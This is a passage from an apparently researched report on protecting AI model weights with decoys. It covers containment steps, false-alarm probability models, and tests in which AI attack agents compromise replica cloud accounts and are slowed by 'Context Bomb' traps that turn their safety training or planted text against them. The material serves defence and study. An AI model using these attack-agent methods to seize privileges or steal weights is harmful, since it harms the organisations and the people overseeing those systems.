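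A 22-minute response is fast enough for an intrusion that takes three hours, if the intruder touches a decoy early. Agents running ARTEX usually touched one within minutes in Tracebit's experiment, which a later section describes. A 22-minute response is too slow for the 15-minute case and for the Sysdig intruder, who had administrator rights after eight minutes.

### What to do, in order

The responder on call first confirms that the alert is real, within a strict time limit. They check that the decoy wasn't accessed by a scheduled test or a known program, look at what else the identity that accessed it has done, and phone that identity's owner. They phone because the intruder may be able to read chat messages. If the owner doesn't answer within, say, five minutes, the responder should move on to stopping the theft. In the example, the key of a training machine is in use from an unknown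 address, so the responder has no reason to wait for an answer.

Next, the responder revokes the session. AWS can't cancel a temporary key before it expires, but it can refuse every request made with the key. Its console has a button that denies all requests from a role's existing sessions, but this would also cut off every other training machine that uses the role. A narrower rule can name the one session in the log, `i-0c1d2e3f4a5b6c7d8`. This rule still works if the intruder controls the machine and fetches a new key from it, because the session name stays the same. S3 checks permission at the start of each request, so a download in progress may finish, but an intruder who fetches files in 8 MB pieces will soon be refused.

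A decoy key needs different treatment, since revoking it achieves nothing. The thief probably found it next to real keys, so the responder has to look up where the decoy was, replace every real secret stored there and check the log to see whether any of them have been used.

To isolate the identity, the responder then has to find everything the intruder could have reached or created with it. The Sysdig intruder used the first stolen key to obtain a new one for an administrator's account, so revoking only the first key would have left the intruder with full control. The search should cover new users, new keys, changed programs and roles that the identity took on. If the intruder has administrator rights, the block should come from the company's central account, where an administrator of the ordinary account can't remove it. The responder should disconnect a compromised machine from the network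 but leave it switched on.

The fourth step is to restrict outbound traffic, in case the intruder has another identity that nobody has found. The company can lower its normal limit, close every route that customers don't need and suspend large transfers between data centres. If its tools allow, it should do this at the same time as the revocation, because none of the other steps works against an unknown key.

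Preserving evidence is the last step, but the earlier steps must not destroy any. Responders should deactivate a stolen key rather than delete it, and should copy a machine's memory and disk before anyone shuts it down, since the memory may hold the intruder's tools and keys. They should also keep a protected copy of the audit log. If the company records reads of its real weights, the byte counts will show how much of the model the intruder took.

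CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, recommends much of the same preparation in its alert *Defending Against Malicious Use of Agentic Offensive Frameworks* (2026). It advises organisations to name people with authority to carry out containment actions that managers have approved and staff have tested, and to practise collecting disk images and memory. Advance approval may save more time than any technical change. The security researcher Florian Roth, quoted in Zorz's *ARTEX, Cairn and friends* (2026), points out that an alert can arrive in seconds while the decision to take a production system offline can take an hour. In that time, a thief with a 1-gigabit connection could copy the 141 GB model three times.

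### When a program should act by itself

Automatic revocation saves the 15 minutes a person needs, but a false alarm could stop a training run. Suppose the run uses 128 machines like the one in the Sysdig case, at $32.77 an hour each, or about $4,200 an hour in total. A false alarm that leaves them idle for two hours and destroys an hour of unsaved work would cost about $12,600.

Let C be the cost of a false alarm, L the loss that an immediate response would prevent, and p the probability that an alert is real. Acting automatically is worthwhile if p is greater than C/(C + L). If C is about $12,000 and L is $1 million, p needs to exceed only about 1.2%, or roughly one real alert in 80. L includes only the extra loss from waiting for a person to respond, not the full value of the weights. It is close to zero if the thief will finish before the program can act, or is still hours away from the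 weights.

The formula also leaves out some costs. Engineers who lose a run because a backup job accidentally read a decoy may insist that the security team turn off the automation. An intruder who discovers the rule could deliberately stop the run by reading a decoy with the training role's key. Responders' emergency accounts should therefore be exempt from automatic lockouts, but any use of them should trigger an alert, and they should be strongly protected against theft.

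Most of this harm comes from blocking more than necessary. A training job writes new checkpoints throughout a run, but usually reads model weights only when it starts or resumes. A program can deny the suspicious identity access to existing weights and still let it read training data and save new checkpoints. The run then continues, and the block disrupts it only if the job restarts.

| Action | Harm if the alarm is false | Who should decide |
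|---|---|---|
| Refuse the identity's requests from unknown addresses | Almost none | A program |
| Stop the identity reading existing weights | Jobs and servers that use it can't restart | A program |
| Lower the limit on outbound traffic | Slow transfers | A program, for critical alerts |
| Revoke all sessions of a training role | The run may stop | The person on call |
| Take a customer service offline | Customers lose access | A named manager, under an approved plan |

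If the person on call finds that the alert had a harmless cause, one command should undo the automatic blocks and restore access. The team should then fix the program that touched the decoy.

### Evicting the intruder or watching

Some responders prefer to watch an intruder for a while before evicting them. An intruder who has been inside for weeks may hold several keys, and blocking one alerts them to switch to another or hide better. Watching can reveal the other keys, so the defender can block them all at once. It can also show what the intruder wants, as Clifford Stoll's false project files did in the 1980s.

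Watching intruders made more sense when they took days over each step. A fast AI attack agent may be carrying out the theft during the half hour a defender spends watching it. Mandiant urges organisations to contain an intrusion before a minor alert becomes a catastrophic compromise.

A defender can protect the weights and still learn about the intruder by immediately blocking the identity's access to the real weights while leaving the decoys reachable. The intruder sees an ordinary "access denied" message and may turn to the dummy folder, which takes three hours to copy at 100 megabits per second. Copying it won't necessarily occupy an automated attacker for that long, because frameworks like ARTEX run several agents at once and another can keep searching. Watching the intruder is therefore reasonable only if the defender has blocked every known route to the weights and somebody is monitoring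 continuously who can evict the intruder immediately. A company without the staff to do this should evict the intruder first and then investigate using the evidence it has saved.

### What companies and standards ask for

Anthropic's 2025 security standard, which it applied to Claude Opus 4, calls for "laying traps for potential attackers". The standard aims to protect model weights against most attackers, including criminal groups and corporate spies, but excludes state-sponsored programmes that specifically target the company. In its May 2025 report, Anthropic lists honeypots under monitoring, alongside central logging and intrusion detection. Anthropic also requires equivalent security from partners that host its models. Its examples include audit logging and access approval, but not decoys or bandwidth limits.

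RAND's 2024 report on securing model weights recommends keeping all copies of the weights on a few closely monitored systems and giving fewer people access to them. Both measures make it easier to stop a theft in time, because the company has fewer outbound network paths to limit and fewer identities to check after an alert.

The US standards agency NIST has a security control for decoys, SC-26, but it is optional. It is not in any of NIST's three baselines, the standard sets of controls for low-, moderate- and high-impact systems, so an organisation can meet even the strictest baseline without using decoys.

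Very little is public about how AI companies use decoys to protect model weights. Anthropic's May 2025 report mentions honeypots in one sentence and gives no details of what they imitate, how quickly staff respond or whether an intruder has ever touched one. Some secrecy is sensible, since describing the decoys would help intruders avoid them. But Anthropic also hires testers to simulate attacks on its systems, and it could publish how often they trip a decoy and how far they get before somebody stops them, without revealing where the decoys are.

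## The chance of catching an intruder and the rate of false alarms

Decoys can prompt a response to an intrusion only if the intruder touches one, and responders won't take alerts seriously if too many are false. Simple probability gives estimates of the chance that an intruder touches a decoy and the share of alerts that are real, although most of the inputs are guesses.

### How many files the intruder opens

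Suppose a bucket holds n real files and k decoys that look just like them, and an intruder opens m different files at random. Write C(a, b) for the number of ways to choose b things from a. The intruder could open C(n+k, m) different sets of files, and C(n, m) of these contain only real ones. Every set is equally likely, so the chance of opening at least one decoy is

P = 1 − C(n, m) / C(n+k, m).

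If an intruder opens 5 files at random from 40 real files and 10 decoys, there are 2,118,760 possible sets, of which 658,008 contain no decoy. The intruder therefore has a 31% chance of missing every decoy and a 69% chance of opening at least one. Multiplying the chances that each file is real, given that the earlier ones were, also gives 31%, with 40/50 for the first file, 39/49 for the second, and so on down to 36/46 for the fifth.

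| Files opened | 1 decoy among 40 real files | 10 decoys among 40 real files |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 20% |
| 5 | 12% | 69% |
| 10 | 24% | 92% |
| 25 | 61% | Over 99.9% |
| 41 | 100% | 100% |

An intruder who searches widely will open a decoy in almost any layout. If 10 of 50 files are decoys, anyone who opens 41 must open at least one. Someone who picks 20 items at random from a long list with the same share of fakes, a fifth, will avoid them all only about 1% of the time. This helps to explain the banking experiment in *WiP*, where a fifth of the loan requests were fake and the fakes exposed every illicit referral.

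For early warning, the intruder also has to open a decoy before finding the file they want. Suppose they open files at random until they reach one particular set of weights. Among that target and the ten decoys, each file is equally likely to be opened first, so the chance that the intruder opens a decoy before the target is 10/11, or 91%. With k decoys the chance is k/(k+1), which is 75% for three decoys, regardless of how many other real files there are.

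Decoys may also be more or less tempting than real files. If the intruder is three times as likely to pick a given decoy as a given real file, the chance that the first file opened is a decoy rises from 20% to 43%. If the decoys look dull and the intruder is a third as likely to pick one, the chance falls from 20% to 8%.

### Intruders who already know the path

An intruder who has read the exact path of the weights in a deployment script can open that one object without triggering an alert, however many decoys the bucket holds. Suppose 40% of intruders know the path and the rest open five files at random, with a 69% chance of opening at least one decoy. The overall chance of an alert is then 0.6 × 69%, or about 41%, and adding decoys to the bucket cannot raise it above 60%.

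Employees are the most likely to know a decoy's path. Bowen, Hershkop and colleagues, in *Baiting Inside Attackers Using Decoy Documents*, distinguish masqueraders, who use somebody else's identity, from traitors, who use their own. Decoys work much better against masqueraders. Ben Salem (2012), in *Towards Effective Masquerade Attack Detection*, argued that people search their own files narrowly because they know them, while a stranger in the same account has to search widely. In Ben Salem's tests, a program that monitored only search behaviour detected every simulated masquerader, with a false-positive rate of 1.12%.

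A traitor's searches look like those of an honest employee. An engineer who trained a model knows where its weights are, has permission to read them and may do so every week, so no decoy in the bucket will reveal that they have started copying the weights for a competitor. Requiring approval for each read, limiting outbound traffic and recording how much each person downloads are better defences. Decoys can still expose an employee who strays beyond their own work, for example by looking through another team's bucket.

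Bowen and colleagues ranked insiders by sophistication, from people who rely on a first glance to privileged users who may know that the system contains decoys. They compared the last case to encryption, where an attacker may know the method but can't read the message without the key. In the same way, an insider who knows that decoys exist should still be unable to pick them out. They called achieving this an open problem, and they had no good way to test their decoys on traitors. The comparison also doesn't cover a thief who knows the path to the real files and so doesn't need to pick out the decoys.

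### Where to put decoys

Decoys work best where an intruder still has to search, and intruders reach most of these places before they reach the weights. A thief who knows the path to a model may not know which identity can read it, so they look for keys on laptops and build servers. If they have a working key but not the path, they look in the model registry. A decoy in either place can catch someone who would go straight to the right file once they reached the bucket. Grafana Labs similarly concluded from its own intrusion that placement matters more than the type of decoy.

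Within each place, the decoy should be easy to find, because each extra action needed to reach it gives the intruder another chance to go elsewhere. Bowen and colleagues measure this by counting the actions needed to bring the decoy into view. A file on the desktop needs none. In the cloud, a decoy entry on the first page of a model registry might need one, and a file three folders down in a bucket might need four.

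Combining several kinds of decoy also improves the chance of detection. *Agentic Cloud Decoys* (Manivannan and Alharthi, 2026) recommends this because an intruder who recognizes and avoids a lone decoy sets off no alarm. If an intruder had a 40% chance of tripping the decoys at each of three stages, and the stages were independent, the chance of detecting the intruder at least once would be 1 − 0.6³, or 78%. The true figure is probably lower, because an intruder who can avoid decoys at one stage is likely to avoid them at the next.

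### How often an alert is real

Even a good detector can produce mostly false alarms if intrusions are rare. *The Exclusion Ratchet* (2026) credits this argument to Axelsson and cites measurements by Yang and colleagues from a security operations centre. The centre received 24,000 to 134,000 alerts a day, and only 0.01% were true attacks. Another 27% were attempts that failed, and 49% were correct detections of activity that had a legitimate business reason.

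Decoys should do much better, but how much better depends on how often innocent people and programs touch them. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, gives the share of alerts that are real. The following example uses assumed inputs: a 1% chance each month that an organisation suffers an intrusion, a 70% chance that an intrusion trips a decoy, and a 2% chance each month that an innocent person or program touches one.

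Over 10,000 such months, intruders would break in 100 times and trip a decoy 70 times. Benign touches would occur in about 200 months. The share of alerts that are real is then

70 / (70 + 200) = 26%.

If the chance of a benign touch were 0.1% a month, there would be only 10 false alarms, and 70 of the 80 alerts (88%) would be real. The table also shows the results if intrusions were ten times rarer.

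| Monthly chance of a benign touch | Alerts that are real, with a 1% monthly chance of intrusion | Alerts that are real, with a 0.1% monthly chance of intrusion |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 7% | 0.7% |
| 2% | 26% | 3% |
| 0.5% | 58% | 12% |
| 0.1% | 88% | 41% |

A 0.1% monthly chance of a benign touch means one about every 83 years, which is hard to achieve in a company with backup jobs, security scanners and new employees. In a company of 200 people, each person could accidentally touch a decoy only once every 17,000 years or so on average. The claim that decoy alerts are nearly always real therefore holds only for decoys that legitimate activity very rarely touches, or for organisations that intruders break into often.

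An alert with a 26% chance of being real still deserves an immediate response. That chance is far above the 1.2% at which automatic blocking becomes worthwhile in the earlier example. It is also about 2,600 times the share of true attacks that Yang and colleagues found among ordinary alerts, though this second comparison is rough because one attack can set off many ordinary alerts.

### What triggers decoys by accident

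Few published studies measure how often legitimate users access decoys by accident, and the most relevant experiment used personal computers. Ben Salem asked four groups of 13 computer science students to plant decoy documents on their own machines, with each student planting 10, 20, 30 or 40 depending on the group. A program recorded accesses to the decoys for about a week. The students accidentally accessed their own decoys, and the number of accidental accesses rose faster than the number of decoys.

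The students could avoid these files more easily than most users because they had chosen the names and locations themselves. One called a decoy `TaxReturnSylvia.pdf` because he knew nobody named Sylvia. The count also left out the first hour, when they were still moving the files around. In a shared cloud account, most staff wouldn't know which files were fake, which could make false alarms more common. But a decoy bucket can be kept far from anyone's daily work, which is hard to arrange on a personal laptop and could make them rarer. Because of these differences, the result doesn't give a false-alarm rate for the cloud.

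Ben Salem also combined decoy touches with the program that monitored searches, which cut the false-positive rate from 1.12% to 0.77%. That rate is per period of computer use, and the tests used periods of two and five minutes. An eight-hour day contains 96 five-minute periods, so at 0.77%, one person working without a break would still cause about three false alarms every four days. A false-alarm rate is hard to judge without knowing the unit of time and how many people it covers.

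Other evidence identifies causes of false alarms without measuring how often each occurs. Manivannan and Alharthi warn that misconfigured automation can reach a decoy, but they tested their system in a clean account without such traffic. Acalvio, which sells decoys, lists curious insiders and credential-scanning tools among the people and programs that might touch one.

A decoy that used to be reliable can start raising false alarms when a routine search lists every account, as one customer's experience suggests. In *Honeytoken alerts FP*, a thread on Microsoft's technical forum, a customer of Microsoft Defender for Identity, which monitors user accounts, complained that its decoy alerts had become "useless". They had always been accurate during the customer's own simulated attacks. The discussion turned to whether queries covering every account in the organisation were setting off the decoys,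 and a reply said that the alert would be split into several types so that customers could exclude queries.

AI coding assistants are a newer cause of false alarms. According to Tracebit's *Context bomb canaries and AI posture*, security teams keep asking whether an alert came from a developer's assistant or an attacker's. Sophos's *When AI agents look like attackers* (2026) found a similar problem with ordinary detection rules. Over seven days in June 2026, rules against credential theft accounted for 56.2% of the AI agent activity that Sophos blocked, counted by machine. In one case, an assistant listed the passwords stored in Windows. The percentage covers only blocked activity, so it doesn't show how often a typical assistant would touch a decoy. However, a decoy key is likely to be in the kind of place these assistants search.

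Tracebit now labels alerts according to whether the customer has approved the AI agent involved. This should speed up investigations, but a "sanctioned" label doesn't prove that the activity is harmless. The approved products include Claude Code, which, Tracebit notes, attackers used in an espionage campaign. Tracebit also gives customers' approved agents instructions to avoid its decoys. If those instructions name the decoys, an intruder who finds the instructions will know what to avoid.

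### Testing the claim of zero false alarms

Trapster's *Canary token* claims that decoys have "no structural false positive", because every alert means that something touched an object it should never have touched. This is true only if "false positive" means an alert raised when nothing touched the decoy. A responder cares whether there is an intruder, so an alert set off by a backup job, a new employee or a coding assistant is a false alarm. The evidence from Ben Salem's students and Microsoft's customer contradicts any claim that decoys produce no false alarms in this sense.

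The weaker claim that decoys raise few false alarms is plausible, but no seller appears to have published the figures needed to check it: how many decoys there were, how long they were in place, how many people and programs could reach them, and how many benign touches occurred. A company can collect these figures itself. If it has had three benign touches in two years, its monthly false-alarm rate is about 12%, and it should fix the causes before it trusts an estimate that assumes 0.1%.

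### Whether to wait for a second touch

A defender could reduce false alarms by ignoring the first touch and waiting for another. Mehrani, Zhan and colleagues (2026), in *When Suspicion Adds Up*, model this choice for honeypots that both honest and malicious insiders sometimes touch. If a person touches each of n decoys at an average rate of λ per week, the chance of at least one touch in T weeks is

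1 − e^(−λnT).

To catch 99% of malicious insiders at their first touch of a decoy, a defender needs enough decoys or enough time for each malicious insider to touch decoys 4.6 times on average. In one of the paper's cases, honest insiders touch decoys a fifth as often, or 0.92 times on average over the same period, so the defender would flag at least 60% of them. Waiting for a second touch lowers that minimum to 28%, and waiting for a third lowers it to 16% or 6%, depending on how readily malicious insiders return to the same decoy.

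These rates are illustrative and describe decoys that staff regularly come across by accident. If honest employees touched decoys a thousandth as often as malicious employees, the first-touch rule would flag only about 0.5% of honest employees, which is still about one person in a company of 200.

The model also treats each detection as an accusation and assigns a cost to each honest person flagged. An investigation costs much less than an accusation, so a company can page someone at the first touch without accusing the employee. Mehrani and colleagues found that the first-touch rule had the lowest cost in six of nine cases when they set the cost of malicious activity at ten times the cost of a false accusation. The theft of model weights may well be that costly relative to a false accusation, since the copying can finish in minutes.

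### How many decoys are enough

Adding decoys raises the chance of catching an intruder, but each decoy raises it by less than the one before and is another file that innocent people might touch, causing a false alarm. The next table assumes 40 real files, an intruder who opens five files at random, a 1% monthly chance of intrusion, and a 0.2% monthly chance of a benign touch for each decoy.

| Decoys | Chance of catching the intruder | Monthly chance of a benign touch | Alerts that are real |
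|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 46% | 1.0% | 32% |
| 10 | 69% | 2.0% | 26% |
| 20 | 88% | 3.9% | 18% |
| 40 | 97% | 7.7% | 11% |

Going from 20 decoys to 40 adds nine percentage points to the chance of catching the intruder and nearly doubles the false alarms. False alarms increase even more if benign touches rise faster than the number of decoys, as they did among Ben Salem's students. Extra decoys can also speed up detection. In one of Mehrani and colleagues' cases, with a rule that required two touches, going from six decoys to ten cut the average time to detection by about a third, though it barely changed the chance of detection, which was already above 99%.

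Whether extra decoys are worth the added false alarms depends on where they go. Forty decoys in one bucket won't catch a thief who already knows the path to the real files, but a few in each of several places might catch that thief at an earlier stage. A company could start with two or three decoys at each stage of a likely intrusion, record every harmless access for a few months, and add more only where false alarms are rare.

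### What silence shows

A month without an alert is weak evidence that nobody has broken in. With the same assumptions as before, intruders break in during 100 of 10,000 months and miss every decoy in 30 of them. In the other 9,900 months there is no intruder. Benign touches remove the same small share of both groups, so they don't affect the result. After a silent month, the chance that an intrusion took place is

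30 / (30 + 9,900) = 0.3%.

If the chance of an intrusion is 1% and an intruder has a 70% chance of touching a decoy, the chance of an intrusion when no alert comes is about 0.3%. This is low mainly because the chance was only 1% before, since silence cuts the odds of an intrusion by a factor of about three. An alert multiplies the odds by about 35 if the chance of a benign touch is 2%, and by about 700 if it is 0.1%.

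A lack of alerts is least reassuring when a company has other reasons to suspect an intrusion. Suppose it discovers that a working key was public for a week and puts the chance of an intrusion at 30%. The table shows how far a lack of alerts should lower that estimate.

| Chance of intrusion before checking the decoys | After silence, if intruders trip a decoy 70% of the time | After silence, if they trip one 20% of the time | After silence, if they know the path and trip nothing |
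|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.3% | 0.8% | 1% |
| 30% | 11% | 26% | 30% |

The company could not safely skip replacing the key in any of these cases. When Bourke and Grzelak posted decoy keys publicly on a text-sharing site, 91% of them raised no alarm during the week.

Further months without an alert add less evidence that no intruder is present than they seem to, because an intruder who goes undetected one month may go undetected the next for the same reason, such as knowing the path or holding a role that the alert rule excludes. If each month gave an independent 70% chance of detecting an intruder, only about 3% would remain undetected after three months. But if 30% of intruders always go undetected and the rest trip a decoy in their first month, the second and third months without an alert add no evidence about an intruder who was there from the start.

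## Tests of decoys against human attackers and AI agents

Researchers can measure how often intruders touch decoys by planting some in a test network and letting people or AI agents attack it. Detection rates have been high, though in some tests even very slight contact counted as a touch.

### Professional attackers among fifty decoys

The Tularosa study, the main controlled test on people, recruited professional red teamers, who test organisations' security by attacking their systems. Ferguson-Walter, Major and colleagues (2021), in *Examining the Efficacy of Decoy-based and Psychological Cyber Deception*, analysed results from 123 of the 139 participants.

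Each participant spent a day attacking their own copy of a simulated network with 25 Windows and 25 Linux machines. They began with a foothold inside the network and had to find valuable targets and ways to break into them. For about half the participants, the network also contained 50 decoys. These answered network scans almost exactly as real machines did but ignored everything else, so every attack on them failed. Some participants in each group read a warning that "there may be deception on the network."

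| Decoys present | Warned of deception | Participants | Successful attacks reported, on average | Average time to first decoy alert | Participants who tried to log in to a decoy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 35 | 8.4 | None possible | None possible |
| No | Yes | 28 | 4.8 | None possible | None possible |
| Yes | No | 30 | 2.3 | 20.6 minutes | 22 |
| Yes | Yes | 30 | 1.9 | 11.7 minutes | 11 |

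Every participant who faced decoys set off an alert before reporting a successful attack on a real machine. This is the study's most relevant result for early warning, but the set-up made it almost inevitable. A single packet to a decoy raised an alert, so anyone who scanned the whole network would trigger dozens. Half the machines were decoys, so even someone who tried five at random without scanning would have had a 97% chance of picking at least one decoy. In a real company, inventory tools and security scanners would set off the same alerts.

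Login attempts are a stricter test. An alarm triggered only by them would have missed about a quarter of the unwarned participants and nearly two thirds of the warned ones.

The decoys also wasted the attackers' time. Of the commands that included a network address, 52% included a decoy's. Participants who faced decoys reported far fewer successful attacks, but this measure depends on what they chose to write down, and 13% of all participants sent no messages during the day. The evidence on theft is weaker. Valuable files left the network in 6 of 60 cases with decoys and 13 of 63 without. Ferguson-Walter and colleagues call this difference significant in their discussion, but their test gave a p-value of 0.055, just above the usual threshold of 0.05.

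The decoys still detected attackers who had been warned. Warned participants touched a decoy sooner and set off more alerts in total, apparently because some went looking for the deception. One wrote, "I think I wasted a lot of time looking for the deception". Warned participants also made fewer login attempts, which Ferguson-Walter and colleagues interpret as a sign that they made less progress. It could also mean that the participants were more careful with machines they distrusted. Only one participant identified any of the decoys, and that person also mistook several real machines for fakes. Some participants whose network had no decoys blamed deception for their failures.

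The participants had one day for work that more than half of them said usually takes a week or longer, and they faced no consequences for setting off an alarm, so they had less reason to be careful than a real thief. But other experiments had similar results. In the Moonraker study, which planted false command results on individual machines, fewer participants finished their task when deception was present, and those who did took longer. Ferguson-Walter (2022) concludes from a series of experiments in *Imposing a Cyber Penalty Against Attackers with Cyber Deception* that decoys slow and confuse experienced attackers.

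### Britain's trials in working organisations

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) has tried decoys in a pilot with 121 British organisations and 14 suppliers. ITPro's *The NCSC touts honeypots and ‘cyber deception’ tactics as the key* reports positive early results, but also a warning that decoys could give organisations a false sense of security.

Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Plugs Gap in Cyber-Deception Guidance* lists five findings from the NCSC. One is that organisations found it hard to measure outcomes, and needed good data and context to get useful information from decoys rather than just noise. Another is that suppliers use terms inconsistently, which makes their products hard to understand and compare.

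An organisation running a field trial can count its decoy alerts, but it doesn't know how many intruders got past the decoys, so it can't calculate the share it caught. The NCSC's trials are therefore more useful for learning what makes decoys hard to run than for estimating how likely an intruder is to trigger them.

### AI models that recognise a trap and still take it

Horizon3, a security company that also supplies decoys, gave the Honeyquest questionnaire to 21 AI models. Prinos, Brush and Denton's *Hacking the Hackers* (2026) describes the results. Each model marked what it would attack in 174 items, such as file listings and web requests. The models gave 10,962 answers in total, which works out to three per model for each item.

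The models marked traps for attack 78.5% of the time, compared with 37% for the 47 people in the original study. Rates for individual models ranged from 61% to 92%. Recognising a trap made little difference, as models still marked 73% of the traps they identified in their written reasoning. Claude Opus 4.8 recognised 98% of the traps and Llama 4 Maverick only 10%, but they marked similar shares for attack, 73% and 68%.

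The models may have fallen for more decoys partly because they marked more items overall. They also found 77.6% of the real weaknesses, compared with 44% for people, and a wrong mark on a questionnaire has no penalty. This makes the comparison with people less striking, but it may still fairly represent an AI attack agent, which can try many leads with little effort.

An intruder who tries everything will trigger decoys but also attack the real targets. Decoys reduced people's attacks on real weaknesses by 22%, but had no statistically reliable effect on AI models' attacks. Prinos and colleagues therefore recommend using decoys to detect AI attackers rather than to divert them. They also recommend making the decoys obvious, since the models took obvious fake passwords and keys at least 83% of the time. A company that also faces human intruders would need some subtler decoys, because people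 are better at spotting obvious ones.

Horizon3's chief executive, Snehal Antani, told reporters that well-placed decoys and a fast response could make AI attackers "completely obsolete". A questionnaire can't support that claim. He also acknowledged that a capable attacker may recognise decoys (Chee, 2026, *Decoys, safe AI hacking help cyberdefenders counter AI-powered attacks*).

An AI agent's instructions can greatly affect how it responds to decoys. Cordeiro, Mongardini and Vasilomanolakis (2026), in *Rouxii*, found that agents briefed on honeypots identified 97% of them, compared with 19% for agents not briefed. Tracebit found that agents warned of possible deception were significantly less likely to reach the worst outcomes. It adds that defenders can't use this directly, because the attacker writes the agent's instructions. But a defender can leave a warning where the agent will read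 it, as one of Tracebit's own traps does.

### AI agents in a replica AWS account

Tracebit has run the largest set of published tests in a cloud environment. Its test range creates copies of an imaginary company's AWS account, each with around 300 resources, including documents, backups, secrets and working code. The most complex version imitates a pharmaceutical company. Tracebit leaves several routes open from a limited starting identity to sensitive data. Without decoys, an AI agent usually needs 15 to 20 minutes to compromise the account fully.

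Building a fair test was difficult. Tracebit says some agents noticed the AWS environment was fake, some found access that earlier agents had left behind, and some completed attacks that the scoring program didn't recognise. Tracebit now starts each run in a clean copy of the environment and repeats each test about ten times per model.

Tracebit's first benchmark covered 951 runs with ten models. The agents took an average of 14 minutes to gain administrator rights. Tracebit reports that in 95.9% of runs, decoys gave a warning before the attack succeeded, and that the median warning came eight minutes before the agent's first critical action.

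In November 2026, Tracebit tested agents running AntiFox, a modified copy of the ARTEX attack framework. The account contained decoys and nine other traps, and the agents could use any of six models. An "objective" meant getting access to protected data, running code or gaining wider permissions.

| Model | Median time to first decoy touch | Runs that reached an objective | Median time to first objective, in those runs |
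|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Cyber | 1 min 31 s | 1 of 10 | 12 min 22 s |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 1 min 46 s | 2 of 10 | 19 min 10 s |
| GLM-5.3 | 2 min 43 s | 5 of 9 | 48 min 18 s |
| Kimi K3 | 3 min 54 s | 1 of 10 | 34 min 4 s |
| Qwen 3.8 Max | 4 min 6 s | 2 of 10 | 39 min 13 s |
| GPT-6 Astra | 12 min 36 s | 0 of 10 | None |

The agents touched a decoy in all 59 runs, but the true miss rate could still be as high as about 5%. At that rate, 59 runs would produce no misses about one time in 20. The agents might also touch a decoy in fewer runs if all the decoys were ordinary ones, since some of the traps are designed to attract attention.

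Tracebit sells decoys, and it also designed the account, chose where to put the decoys and wrote the scoring program. It could have placed the decoys where agents would find them, though a good defender would try to do the same. The agents had little reason to be stealthy, because nobody would evict them after an alert. The range also had no ordinary staff or routine software, so the test measured detection rates but no false-alarm rate.

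How easily attacks succeed also depends on the environment. Tracebit tested its agents in an account built to be vulnerable, and without traps they reached an objective in nearly every run. In a test by Ensign InfoSecurity, which Chee also describes, all ten models broke in, but at least half struggled to consistently steal credentials and move between systems.

No published test appears to have used a real training cluster. In Tracebit's accounts, the agents had to explore to find anything of value, which gave them many chances to touch a decoy. The 59 out of 59 result therefore doesn't apply to an intruder who already knows the path to the weights.

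### Separating the warning from the slowing

Tracebit's added traps, which it calls Context Bombs, are decoys, or material placed around decoys, meant to change what an AI agent does next. The November agents reached an objective in 11 of 59 runs with decoys and traps, and in 58 of 60 runs with neither. This comparison can't separate the effect of the traps from the effect of the decoys.

Tracebit's earlier *Making attacking agents pay* (2026) reports 773 runs with seven models. The baseline account already contained ordinary decoys, yet the agents reached an objective in 70 of 71 baseline runs. With all nine traps added, they did so in 13 of 70. Ordinary decoys therefore did almost nothing to stop the agents, and the traps account for most of the reduction. A graphic in the study misleadingly labels the baseline "without deception" and "no alert", although those accounts had decoys.

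Nobody responded to the alerts in these tests, so the value of the warning depends on how much time a responder would have had. In the October baseline, 41 of 71 runs had reached an objective within five minutes, about as long as a CloudTrail entry can take to arrive. A person who needed 22 minutes to respond would have been too late in most of the baseline runs. The traps delayed the attackers, since none of the 70 runs with all nine traps had reached an objective within five minutes. In November, the gap between the median first touch and the median first objective was 30 minutes or more for three models, but only about 11 minutes for GPT-5.6 Cyber. These gaps are rough, because the median first objective covers only the few runs that succeeded.

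An early objective need not mean that the model weights are gone, because the agent still has to copy them.

One of the traps is a set of encrypted files that take real effort to crack. With this trap alone, all ten agents running GLM still reached an objective, but the average time to their first rose from 4.0 to 31.2 minutes. Another trap is a decoy service that keeps producing data. One GLM agent worked through 825 pages made from the same six fragments, and recognised that the supply was effectively endless. A third trap, called Grandstanding, is meant to get the agent to describe its access and intentions.

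The most effective trap with published figures is a fake security report that labels genuinely vulnerable resources as decoys. With this report alone, four of the models reached an objective in 2 of 40 runs, down from 39 of 40. Some agents believed the report and stopped early. But the report also accurately lists the company's weak points, and Tracebit found that agents using Astra reached objectives sooner with it than without it. A human intruder might also doubt the labels and check the resources. A company that knows its weaknesses well enough to write such a report should fix them first.

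Tracebit's original Context Bomb was a short text that triggered the agent's safety training. In 152 runs with five models, placing the text in a decoy secret reduced the agents' success by roughly 90%, according to Tracebit. Claude Opus 4.8 gained administrator rights in 93% of runs without the text and in none with it. Because the method relies on safety training, it may fail against open models that users have modified not to refuse. The October study's results don't depend on refusals or blocks by the model's provider, because Tracebit excluded runs that ended in either.

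*Cloak, Honey, Trap*, an academic paper by Ayzenshteyn, Weiss and Mirsky, describes similar work with honeytokens and loops that exploit language models' biases and limited memory. Booz Allen, a consultancy that promotes such defences, reports that its strongest set-up cut attackers' success by more than 95% in two-hour tests. That set-up also used automatic responses, so the figure doesn't isolate the effect of the decoys.

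A model's results with one attack tool may not carry over to another. Agents using Astra reached an objective in 8 of 10 runs with all nine traps in October, but in none of 10 runs in the ARTEX copy in November. Ten runs are too few to say how much of the difference is due to the tool. Tracebit says that more capable models have been harder to deceive, and it expects future models to learn from its published research.

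The traps also raised the attackers' model fees from $1.33 to $31.10 for each objective reached. This could discourage someone who attacks thousands of companies at random, but not a thief who wants model weights worth millions. Such a thief can also try again. If each attempt had an independent 11-in-59 chance of success, the chance that at least one of ten would succeed is 87%. The defender therefore has to use the alerts from early attempts to block later ones.

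### Decoys that trigger a response

Two academic tests from November 2026 connected decoys to an automatic response. In *A Gingerbread House for LLM Agents* (Roh, Ryu and colleagues, 2026), an AI model reads a web application's source code before any attack and plans fake pages and keys to add to the application. When a visitor uses one of them, a separate program sends all that visitor's later requests to an isolated copy of the application, so any attack that then succeeds does so on the copy.

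Roh and colleagues tested this on web applications with known flaws. In every test, they told the attacking agents to be sceptical of convenient shortcuts.

| Attacker | Applications | Compromised without the defence | Compromised with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 40 | 26 | 5 |
| ARTEX | The same 40 | 20 | 0, with valid results for 31 |
| ARTEX | 20 new ones | 15 | 0 |

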